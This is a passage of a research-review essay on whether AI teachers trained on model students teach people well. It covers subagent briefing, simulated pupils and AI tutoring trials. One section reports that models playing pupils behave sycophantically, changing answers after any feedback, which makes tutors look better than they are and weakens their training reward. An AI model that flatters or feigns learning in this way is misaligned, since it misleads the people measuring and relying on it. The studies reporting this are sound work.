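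In one set of simulated household tasks, the student has to put two objects somewhere but often places only one. The teacher identified this error and wrote a strategy for finding and placing the second. Before using any new strategy, the program tests the student on reserved tasks with the new advice, the old advice and no advice. The student gets a strategy in at most about half of its practice and no advice in the final test.

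Students taught this way completed 93.9% of the household tasks, compared with 86.7% for the same kind of training without hints. Success was lower than without hints when the teacher didn't test its strategies first (79.8%) and when the strategies appeared in every prompt.

Withdrawing help protects a human learner from becoming dependent on it, and the same danger exists here. But the reason for giving help in the first place is specific to how these models train. Like the tutors trained by reinforcement learning, the student learns from the contrast between its better and worse attempts at the same task. If all of them fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare. With a chance of success p and a group of G attempts, the probability of getting a mixture is:

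1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is about 8% when the student has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and 99% when it has a 50% chance. A hint that raises the student's chance from 1% to 50% therefore makes it about 13 times as likely to learn from the task. Zhang and colleagues tell the teacher to start withdrawing a strategy once the student succeeds more than half the time without it, a threshold they derived from this calculation rather than from studies of children.

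AutoScaffold refutes the strict claim, even the narrower version that excludes subject knowledge. Its teacher works through a whole training run without direction, and reaches its goal by diagnosing errors, tracking a learner, choosing the next step and explaining. The student it improves is also an agent that acts over many steps. Developers set up the training and chose its goal, but that is true of most autonomous systems.

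### Which parts use facts about people

The partial claim survives if none of this depends on what is peculiar to human learners. For most of these methods, the closest human practice is easy to name, but the facts behind it come from measuring models:

| Component | Closest practice in human tutoring | Facts about people it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the teacher the solution | Preparing a lesson with the answer key | None |
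| Solution term | Checking whether the pupil can now get the answer | None |
| Surprise term | Avoiding steps the pupil can't follow | None |
| DiagEvo's diagnosis | Finding out where a pupil's working went wrong | None |
| Estimating the benefit of an explanation | Helping where a pupil is stuck | None |
| Personalised explanations | Explaining in a way that suits this pupil | Human-written examples, chosen by their effect on a model |
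| AutoScaffold's hints | Support that fades as the pupil improves | The general principle, but not the threshold |

The language models used as teachers in these experiments all learned to write from human text, including textbooks and answers to students' questions. Their explanations may therefore be good partly because they follow habits that suit human readers. None of the experiments separates the effect of those habits from other influences.

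A teacher meant for people must also adapt to different pupils. To develop one, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sherpa*, took six kinds of help from education research, such as breaking a problem into subgoals or comparing two approaches. They first told each student model to prefer one kind, but the students did not clearly benefit more from that kind. So they added a filter that blocks any other kind and sends back a scripted complaint. The teacher had to work out from the complaints which kind the filter allowed for each student.

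The trained teacher raised the students' accuracy to 69.0%, compared with 48.6% for the untrained version. Much of that gain must come from getting past the filter, because a teacher trained with students who had no preferences raised accuracy to only 52.0%. Training barely changed the teacher's own problem-solving and made the teacher slightly worse at locating mistakes. The differences between students had to come from research on people, because the model students did not differ in these ways on their own.

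### Reading a student's mind

One could object that none of this is the same skill as human tutoring, because Cetin and colleagues could read the student model's exact probability for every word of the solution, which nobody can do with a child. If the method depends on those probabilities, a teacher trained this way has learned to use information that human tutors will never have.

When Saha and colleagues let a teacher model use the student model's true probabilities instead of its own estimates, the student's best accuracy rose from 71% to 81%. A tutor of people has to estimate these probabilities from the pupil's answers. Estimating a pupil's chance of solving a type of problem to within ten percentage points takes about 100 answers, and the pupil's ability would change in the meantime.

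But a teacher can learn without them. Macina and colleagues make their tutor pass a judge's checks and lower its reward when it is wordy, but they measure what the student learned by marking 16 attempts at a new problem. Sherpa also measures a student's improvement by marking its answers. Both systems are meant to become tutors for people. Researchers can mark a person's answers in the same way, though they can't reset the person between attempts. The surprise term is harder to replace, because a tutor can sometimes pause to ask what a pupil expects to come next, but can't do so at every word.

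The goal of helping a learner reach an answer by steps it can follow applies to both people and models, but a teacher can read probabilities only from a model. A teacher that relies on those readings may be excellent at teaching models without having learned anything about how to find out what a child is thinking.

This matters most for the comparative claim. Feedback from a model student is exact and cheap. AutoScaffold's teacher, for example, costs a few dollars for an entire training run. Even if a discovery about teaching would eventually help both people and models, models are likely to benefit first.

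## How lead agents instruct subagents

When an agent halfway through a job hands part of the work to another agent, it has to explain the work in words. It can't wait for training, which lets a teacher model change its student permanently.

Willison's *Subagents* describes how coding agents instruct subagents. The lead agent writes a brief and starts what is in effect a fresh copy of itself, which sees the brief but not the conversation that led to it. The copy has the lead's general knowledge, such as how relays work, but it doesn't know a fact from the conversation, such as that a pump is broken, unless the brief includes it. Using subagents saves space in the lead's context. Models can take in about a million tokens at most, and often do better with fewer than 200,000, so it helps if a subagent reads fifty files and reports only the two that matter.

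### A vague brief and a good one

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early version of the system, which used models that are now several generations old. A lead agent planned the research, started several subagents to search in parallel, read their reports and decided whether to start more. At first, it wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that brief, one subagent researched the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025.

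Anthropic concluded that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Here is how a brief for one of those subagents might cover them (the wording of the good brief is invented):

| Part of the brief | Vague brief | Good brief |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Research the semiconductor shortage | Find out which chips carmakers ran short of in 2021, and why |
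| Output | Nothing | Up to five causes, each with a date and a link |
| Tools and sources | Nothing | Search company reports and trade statistics before news articles |
| Boundaries | Nothing | Leave out 2025, which another subagent is covering. Stop after 15 searches |

A good brief includes information the subagent could not work out for itself, such as what the other subagents are doing and what the lead wants back. It doesn't explain general knowledge, such as what a semiconductor is. Length alone doesn't make a brief better. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides, gives an example of a vague brief that ends by asking the subagent to be thorough. The subagent still has to guess which question to answer and when to stop.

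Current agents write reasonable briefs without much prompting. Willison asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make a text-comparison page on his website highlight individual changed characters. Before editing anything, it sent a subagent to find the relevant code. The brief listed four kinds of code to look for, three folders to check and five keywords to search for. It left out the highlighting because the subagent didn't need to know about it to find the code.

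### Sending the whole conversation

If the subagent struggles because it missed the conversation, the lead could just send it the conversation. This applies the earlier suggestion that agents can copy a file instead of teaching.

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of instructing subagents on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that take several steps of searching, reading and calculating. Subagents received an instruction alone, an instruction with the lead agent's entire history, or an instruction with context the lead had selected. The paper reports average accuracy of 86%, 84% and 96%, respectively. Those averages don't match its results by difficulty level, which work out to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%.

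In both sets of figures, sending everything was no better than sending the instruction alone, and selecting what to send did best. The evidence is weak, though, because a difference of four questions could easily be chance. Every subagent also saw the user's original question, so none started without any context.

Ruan and colleagues blame irrelevant material in the full history. If they are right, leaving out what the reader doesn't need seems to help agents as well as people. The first view's account of attention, in which sparing the reader's working memory does nothing for an agent, would then need a correction. The figure of four chunks still applies only to people.

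Selecting has its own risk, because a lead may lose information when it retells what it found. The UT Austin slides warn that source links, qualifications and open questions disappear first when one agent summarises another's summary. They advise giving the next agent the location of the original file. A lead can do that and also say what to look for in the file, so it doesn't have to choose between copying files and writing a good brief.

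### Replacing the lead

The lead agent in Ruan and colleagues' system, AOrchestra, does none of the work itself. It has ten turns, and at each one it either gives a final answer or delegates a subtask, specifying the subagent's instruction, context, tools and model.

With Gemini 3 Flash as both lead and subagent, the system correctly answered 80% of 165 GAIA questions. When Ruan and colleagues replaced the lead with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and kept the same subagent, accuracy fell to 57%. Gemini 3 Flash working alone with a simpler method got 49%, so even a weak lead may have improved accuracy.

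Bad briefs are only one possible cause of the 23-point fall. The weaker lead also divided up the question, chose the tools, interpreted the reports and decided when to stop, and it could have done any of these badly. Ruan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 records of Gemini 3 Flash acting as lead, which raised accuracy to 68%. The trained lead made 56% more attempts than before and cost nearly twice as much per question, so part of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

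Besides writing briefs, a lead corrects its own mistakes and passes findings from one subagent to the next. In one task, a lead had to find how many of the twelve zodiac figures in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art have a visible hand. In its first brief, it suggested catalogue numbers that turned out to belong to unrelated drawings, and it ruled them out in the second. The fifth subagent ran out of time, but it had noticed that the snake's hands were inside its sleeves, and the lead told the sixth. The lead gave the correct answer, 11, on its tenth turn.

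The lead agent diagnosed failed attempts, as a tutor does, but it used each diagnosis to improve the next brief and never gave the subagent that had failed another try.

### Knowing what a helper is good at

Much as a tutor adapts to the pupil, a lead agent that can choose among different models has to account for what each one does well. According to Anthropic's documentation, the lead agent in Claude Code decides when to use a specialised subagent by reading a short description of it.

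Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionBench*, tested whether such descriptions help. Each of 11 models took a turn as lead and could call on the other ten, which saw only the text of the subtask. The tasks were GAIA questions, customer-service conversations and exercises in calling software functions, with 23,375 attempts in all. Gao, Wang and colleagues had already measured every model's skills on separate tasks, so they could count how often a lead chose the helper with the best record on the skill it needed:

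| What the lead knew about its helpers | Chose the best helper |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Profiles compiled from public claims, in its prompt | 7.5% |
| Profiles written by AI judges, in its prompt | 15.5% |
| Profiles of measured results, in its prompt | 20.8% |
| Profiles of measured results, to look up when needed | 29.5% |

Choosing at random would be right about 10% of the time. Leads that saw only names made about 48 good choices out of 339 (14%). Leads that could look up profiles made about 36 out of 122 (30%), doubling the share of good choices but delegating less. They may have improved mostly by dropping doubtful delegations.

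Choosing better helpers made no measurable difference to the results. On GAIA, leads scored 40.7% when they had only the helpers' names and 40.8% when they could look up profiles. One likely reason is that the leads did most of the work themselves. Gao, Wang and colleagues estimate, on optimistic assumptions, that giving every task to the model with the best record would have added 15 to 31 points. Most of that gain would come from replacing weak leads with stronger models. DecisionBench doesn't score the briefs that leads write, so it can't show whether a well-chosen helper then failed for lack of information.

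*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has 400 problems of eight kinds, including writing long documents, searching the web and finding the cause of a software failure. The lead can't use tools or answer by itself, so it has to delegate to six cheaper models, choosing among them using descriptions written from public information. With the same six models available, the average score was 50.5 when GPT-5.4 led and 25.2 when Qwen3-30B did. As with AOrchestra, the difference reflects everything a lead does, not only how it instructs subagents.

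Gao, Jin and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 notes from its own earlier runs, containing general workflows, practical tips and profiles of how each helper had performed. Scores on four kinds of problem rose by between 0.3 and 6.5 points. Removing the profiles lowered scores by 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.8 for the tips and 1.2 for the workflows. Scores typically vary by 0.7 to 1.6 points between identical runs, so the order of these three effects is uncertain. The notes also came from runs on SwarmBench itself, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with its problems.

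In both benchmarks, a record of how helpers had performed was more useful than published descriptions of them. Similarly, a teacher can learn more about Max's subtraction from his answers than from his school year. But these profiles contain only facts about models.

### Briefing without building skill

The teaching skill that matters most in writing a brief is forming a very simple model of the learner, which means judging what a capable reader who has seen none of the job will be missing. The lead doesn't have to be more capable than the subagent to do this. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a team of agents that proved a theorem from quantum physics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the pattern reused most, a cheap agent searched the library of existing results and wrote a memo for a stronger agent,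 which then wrote the proof. The cheap agent was useful because it had read material that the stronger one had not.

A lead agent instructs a subagent without aiming to build lasting skill, like someone dictating the steps of a single pump repair. A subagent usually ends when its task is done, so the lead has no reason to withhold an answer, set practice or gradually withdraw help.

Even so, this bears on the strict claim. Judging what a reader lacks is a teacher's skill, and one of the tests proposed at the outset was whether an agent uses such skills to brief its subagents. A defender of the claim could reply that all clear communication requires this skill, even writing a recipe. That is fair, but it excludes from "teaching" much of what makes an explanation good. The partial claim is unaffected either way, because none of these briefs depends on how people forget or what they tend to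 misunderstand.

### Notes that outlast the agent

Written notes come closer to teaching, because other agents can use them after the agent that wrote them has finished. Anthropic had an agent try a faulty software tool dozens of times and then rewrite the tool's description to warn of the problems it found. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

Lu, Tjoa and Cirac's agents kept shared notes on what they had tried and whether it had worked. Agents in later sessions don't read earlier conversations, and the researchers say that without the notes these agents would have investigated every dead end again. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by running the project without notes. They have released a selection of the notes for use in other projects, since many of the techniques in them are not specific to this theorem.

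SwarmBench partly tests whether a strong model's notes help other models. Gao, Jin and colleagues gave notes from GPT-5.4's runs to four other leads on four kinds of problem, and scores rose in 14 of the 16 combinations. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for long documents rose from 40.5 to 51.4, while DeepSeek V3.2 got slightly worse at two of the four kinds of problem. But every lead received the same notes, and the trial didn't compare them with notes from each lead's own runs. It can't show whether GPT-5.4's notes helped more than a weaker model's own notes would have, or whether tailoring the notes to each lead would help.

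Notes on one kind of problem did not always help with another. Notes on the three other kinds of problem raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on long documents by 0.8 to 8.9 points, but notes on other kinds of problem lowered its score on web searches from 19.1 to between 11.4 and 18.5.

An agent with such a file can do something new without help from the agent that wrote it, which meets part of the definition of teaching, but it still depends on the file. Training Qwen3-8B on Gemini 3 Flash's records did change the model itself, although the researchers did the teaching, as in ordinary distillation.

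### Whether practice at delegating would make a better tutor

None of these studies tested whether training a model to delegate makes it better at teaching people. Ruan and colleagues tested their trained lead agent on GAIA, a benchmark with no human learners.

Some of the skill of briefing subagents might carry over to teaching people. A model that has learned to consider what the reader of a brief hasn't seen may be quicker to notice that a pupil has never seen the symbol for a relay. But a subagent is unusually easy to write for, because it mainly lacks information, which the lead can supply in a paragraph. Max, by contrast, has a faulty way of subtracting, and a fuller statement of the problem 437 − 284 wouldn't correct it.

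Training for delegation could also make a tutor worse. It rewards briefs that leave the reader nothing to work out, while Stilerman and colleagues found that their tutor had to unlearn the habit of explaining everything. The trained tutor would most likely explain more clearly but be no better at deciding when not to explain. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to be tutored by a lead agent such as Qwen3-8B from either before or after its delegation training, then testing them later without the tutor.

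## Whether lessons that work on model students work on people

The most direct test of whether teaching is one skill is to train a teacher on model students and measure how much people learn from it. Some of the teacher's improvement should carry over to people if the skill is general, but it should disappear if good teaching depends mainly on facts about people that aren't true of the model students.

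Developers try to build those facts in by using simulated students, which are language models made to act as human learners. Adak and colleagues found simulated students in 14 of the 88 tutoring studies they reviewed. If a tutor improved with simulated students but not with people, the reason might be that teaching models and teaching people are different skills, or only that the simulated students didn't act enough like people. Telling these explanations apart requires first checking how closely the simulated students resemble people.

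### Predicting a pupil's next message

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, checked it against about 1,900 real conversations from Eedi, an online maths platform where human tutors help middle-school pupils by chat. A model reads a conversation up to some point and writes the pupil's next message, which the researchers compare with what the pupil really wrote. Three of their seven measures are whether the two messages are of the same kind (such as an answer or a request for information), whether both are right or both wrong, and, when the pupil made a mistake, whether the model made the same one:

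| Simulated student | Same kind of message | Both right or both wrong | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to act as a student | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini, told how it would be scored | 58% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real conversations | 67% | 57% | 7% |
| The same model, trained further on the measures | 68% | 58% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of this pupil's behaviour | 51% | 68% | 19% |

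The prompted models did slightly better than the trained ones in the second column because both they and the pupils mostly gave right answers. Training on real conversations helped with most of the other measures, even though the trained model was much smaller. The model in the last row had an unfair advantage, since its summary covered the conversation it had to predict, but it still missed four out of five mistakes.

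Even a perfect simulator would score below 100%, though nobody knows how far below, because the same pupil might write something else on another day. But the first row matters for the tutors trained by reinforcement learning, because Scarlatos and colleagues adapted its prompt from the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used for their model student.

### How a simulated Max would flatter his tutor

Adak and colleagues list several ways in which simulated students go wrong, and note that each makes the tutor look better than it is. Suppose a model plays Max, who answers 253 to 437 − 284 because he takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column. Three of these failures might look like this:

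- **Feigned confusion.** The simulated Max says he isn't sure what to do when the top digit is smaller. That tells the tutor exactly what it was supposed to find out. The real Max isn't confused and has nothing to ask.
- **Leaked competence.** The tutor sets 437 − 264 to see what Max does. The simulated Max answers 173, which is right, because the model playing him can subtract. The tutor gets credit for a lesson it never gave.
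- **Learning too readily.** The tutor repeats the instructor's mistake and tells Max that he borrowed but forgot to reduce the 4. The simulated Max thanks the tutor and changes his answer to 153. The same advice only baffled the real Max.

Scarlatos and colleagues found that models prompted to act as pupils asked for information more often than real pupils did, and less often went off topic or just acknowledged the tutor. *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026) describes 15 trainee teachers who practised on "Josh", a simulated fifth-grader looking for a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. They reported that he was sometimes "too smart" and talked too much, which made it harder to draw out his thinking.

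The third failure has the best evidence. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, had models play a pupil who has given a wrong answer. One of their examples has Max's bug, with 63 as the answer to 182 − 125. The pupil then gets feedback that addresses the real misconception, feedback that addresses a different one, or only the news that the answer is wrong. They score the model by how much more often the right feedback leads to the right answer:

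score = F_T − ½ × (F_M + F_G)

F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of pupils who switch to the right answer after targeted, misdirected and generic feedback. A pupil who responds only to the right explanation would score 1, and one who responds equally to anything would score 0. On arithmetic problems, the results included:

| Model playing the pupil | Targeted | Misdirected | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
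| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

If GPT-OSS-120B were the pupil, a tutor that worked out the misconception would succeed 96% of the time, and one that only said "wrong, try again" would succeed 93% of the time. Training a tutor on such a pupil therefore gives it almost no extra reward for diagnosing misconceptions. This may partly explain why competent tutors produced such similar gains in the simulated student that Macina, Kapur and Sachan used.

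The prompt gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so they had to guess which feedback fitted. That is only part of the explanation, because when Do and colleagues first asked the models to explain the wrong answer, the stronger ones often described the right misconception, then dropped it after any feedback. A bigger gap is that nobody gave the same feedback to real pupils. Some children who hear only that 63 is wrong will find the right method, and VanLehn had found that bugs can vanish mid-test. A lifelike score is presumably between 0 and 1, but we can't tell where from this study.

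In these tests, models that were better at solving the problems simulated students less faithfully. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call the underlying difficulty the "competence paradox". A model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge shapes its answers even when it plays a novice. If they are right, better models alone won't produce better simulated students.

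Do and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on examples of pupils who changed their answer only after the right feedback, which raised its score by 0.56 on arithmetic and 0.25 on Eedi's problems. But another language model wrote those examples to fit the researchers' rule, so the trained model behaves the way the researchers think pupils do, which may or may not be how pupils behave.

### Getting a model to make human mistakes

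Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, tried to produce realistic misconceptions without collecting any from pupils. Their method, MISTAKE, works like this:

1. A model proposes wrong answers to a maths question.
2. A second model guesses what misconception would lead to each one.
3. A third model sees the question and the misconception, and works out what a pupil who held it would answer.
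4. If that matches the original wrong answer, the example counts for more in training. If the third model gives the correct answer, the program discards the example.
5. The second and third models train on the examples, and the process starts again.

For example, the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 27. If a pupil answers 17, the second model might guess that they think the range is just the largest number. A pupil who thought so would answer 17, so the guess passes. A vaguer guess, such as that the pupil doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest, fits many wrong answers and would probably not lead back to 17. Brown and VanLehn had similarly required a bug to reproduce a pupil's answers, but across a whole test.

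Ross and Andreas then gave the models misconceptions that teachers had described and asked which of four answers each would produce. Training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 40.8% to 44.4%, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-4.1, without the training, scored 66.3%, although it could solve 92.4% of the problems. The method helped more with generating wrong answers. When the researchers kept only answers that passed the check, the share that matched one written by a teacher rose from 23% to 37%. Teachers wrote these answers to reflect mistakes they expect, so a match is only indirect evidence of what pupils do.

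A simpler idea is to make a model worse at the subject and hope it fails as a beginner would. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) summarises an experiment by Hayakawa and Saggion, who prompted or altered models to act like people learning a second language. They then compared the models' choices on reading questions with those of real learners. Prompts meant to weaken the models could lower their scores, but didn't reliably produce the learners' pattern of errors.

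This evidence favours the partial claim. A model doesn't learn which mistakes people make by being generally capable or by being made deliberately less capable. Records of real pupils helped more, but they made models better at imitating pupils, which an agent working alone has no reason to do.

### A chess tutor trained on simulated players

*StudentSim* describes simulated students built from such records. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois first trained a small model on the pooled records of many learners, then made a separate copy for each of 60 people and trained it on that person's own records. They scored how well each copy matched its person's responses, and how often it reached the right answer after guidance from a tutor (1 is a perfect score):

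| Subject | Matches the person: GPT-5.4 | Matches the person: StudentSim | Corrects itself: GPT-5.4 | Corrects itself: StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (30 people) | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing (15) | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Maths (15) | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

In chess, the trained copies predicted about half of their players' moves, more than twice as many as GPT-5.4 did. The gains in the other two subjects were small.

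The last two columns are harder to interpret because they compare the simulated student with the correct answer instead of with what the person did next. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance later and the original learners never saw it, so there was no next response to compare. A simulated player who corrects 91% of his blunders after one piece of advice scores higher than one who corrects 72%, even if real players correct far fewer. The measure can therefore favour simulated students who learn more easily than people do. The researchers rightly argue that a tutor can't judge guidance by its effect on a student who ignores it. But a student who improves after any guidance is no more useful for this, and the researchers didn't test whether their simulated students also improved after bad guidance.

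They then trained a chess tutor by rewarding it when the simulated player's next move improved. Competitive players rated explanations from this tutor and two others without knowing which tutor had written them. They judged 90.5% of this tutor's explanations free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and 75.7% for one with no such training. They rated the quality of its guidance 3.31 out of 5, compared with 3.08 and 2.99 for the other two.

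The simulated students may not fully explain why the winning tutor did better. Its reward also penalised it for misdescribing the board and favoured the intended teaching style, while the GPT-5.4 version had neither addition. The study also doesn't show that anyone's chess improved, because the raters only judged the explanations.

### Chess concepts taught to a network and to grandmasters

In another chess experiment, people did have to learn something, and the model student was not designed to resemble a person. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without training on human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

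They represented each concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with a worse line it had considered, and looked for the simplest v that satisfied:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal activity along the better and worse lines, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. The better line therefore has at least as much of the concept as the worse line throughout. Other positions where the same v separates good play from bad serve as examples of the concept.

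Many such patterns are useless, so the researchers tested whether another network could learn them. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the example positions. They trained it on some examples of each pattern and tested it on others. For the patterns that passed, it learned faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This screening removed 97.6% of the patterns, and a check for ideas already present in human games removed 27.1% of the rest.

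Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each was given a different set of three or four. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated to that square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work.

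| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. That looks too small, because given how many scores rose and fell, the spread between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The evidence for learning is therefore weaker than reported, though the gain is still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

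The experiment had no comparison group that studied other positions, so the gain could come partly from easier puzzles in the final phase. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the second phase may have primed the players to look for surprising moves in general. Solutions counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's choice.

The grandmasters never saw the concepts that the network had failed to learn, so the experiment can't show whether success with a machine student predicts success with a person. Schut and colleagues say it is hard to tell beforehand which concepts people can learn.

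Even so, examples that a machine chose and researchers screened on another machine seem to have helped people, which supports the view that choosing examples is a general skill. But the grandmasters did much of a tutor's work themselves, because they got moves without any explanation and had to work out the ideas behind them. A beginner shown the same queen sacrifice probably couldn't do that, and would learn only that AlphaZero sometimes gives up its queen.

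### Measuring one teacher on both kinds of learner

No study seems to have compared how much models and people learn from the same teacher under matching conditions. The AlphaZero experiment comes closest, since a network and chess grandmasters both studied examples of the same concepts and then faced new examples. But the network was trained towards AlphaZero's preferences among moves, while the grandmasters studied a few solutions. Most of the tutors trained on simulated students have never taught people in an experiment that measured learning.

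A proper comparison would have several tutors teach both simulated students and randomly assigned people, then test the people later without the tutor. If the tutors that did best with models also did best with people, developers could trust simulated students as a guide. Two tutors would not be enough, because the two rankings would match by chance half the time. Even with ten tutors and 100 people per tutor, or 1,000 people in all, small differences between tutors would be hard to detect.

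## What tutoring trials find when the AI is taken away

Few studies of AI tutors measure what people have learned. Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 studies and found that 34 measured some later result for a learner or a task, but only ten measured learning. Only nine measured a result for a tutor that estimated what the learner knew, based its help on that estimate and followed an explicit teaching strategy, so there is little evidence about whether such an estimate helps people.

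### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023 and used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared three ways of practising maths among nearly 1,000 pupils. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. A teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without laptops, books or notes. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had practised. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions during practice:

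- **Textbook.** Pupils had their course books and notes.
- **Plain chatbot.** Pupils had a laptop with a chat window. GPT-4's instructions contained the problem and told it to act as a tutor.
- **Guarded tutor.** Pupils had the same chat window, but the instructions also contained the correct solution, the mistakes teachers expected and advice on responding to them. They told GPT-4 to give hints instead of answers.

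The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports results that correspond to these average scores out of 100, after adjusting for differences such as pupils' earlier grades:

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations (SD). The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but pupils who used it did no better in the exam than pupils with a textbook, and the estimate makes a gain of more than about 0.08 SD unlikely. The guardrails therefore prevented most of the harm to exam scores.

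Bastani and colleagues think the harm came mainly from pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch" and doing less of the thinking themselves. Practice scores counted towards their grades, so pupils had a reason to want the answers. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent GPT-4 that message ten times for each problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors lowered pupils' practice scores, but pupils did not do noticeably worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where GPT-4's reasoning was usually faulty. Its slips in arithmetic may have done some harm.

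Pupils who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the guarded tutor thought it had improved their exam performance. A survey would have missed both results. The exam came at the end of the same session, so the trial doesn't show how much anyone remembered a week later.

Adults who already have the basic skills can also learn less with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

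In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The difference was 0.74 SD, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably useful practice.

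Unlike the Turkish pupils, these programmers gained little from the AI even while they had it. They finished about two minutes sooner on average than those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, all 26 programmers with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The trial tested a coding assistant, not a tutor. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could, and gave the quiz immediately after the tasks. In two pilot studies, 35% and 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so for the main trial Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Without such checks, a trial may measure assisted performance when it is meant to measure unassisted performance.

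### What people asked the AI to do

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the programmers who had AI by how they used it:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
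| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The groups were also tiny. Still, the seven people who asked only about concepts scored about the same as those with no AI. Using the assistant thoughtfully seems to have avoided the harm, but there is little sign that they learned more than they would have alone.

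A trial with students had a more encouraging result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI, which in practice meant ChatGPT without instructions to act as a tutor. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and returned about a week later for a longer test and another essay, again without AI.

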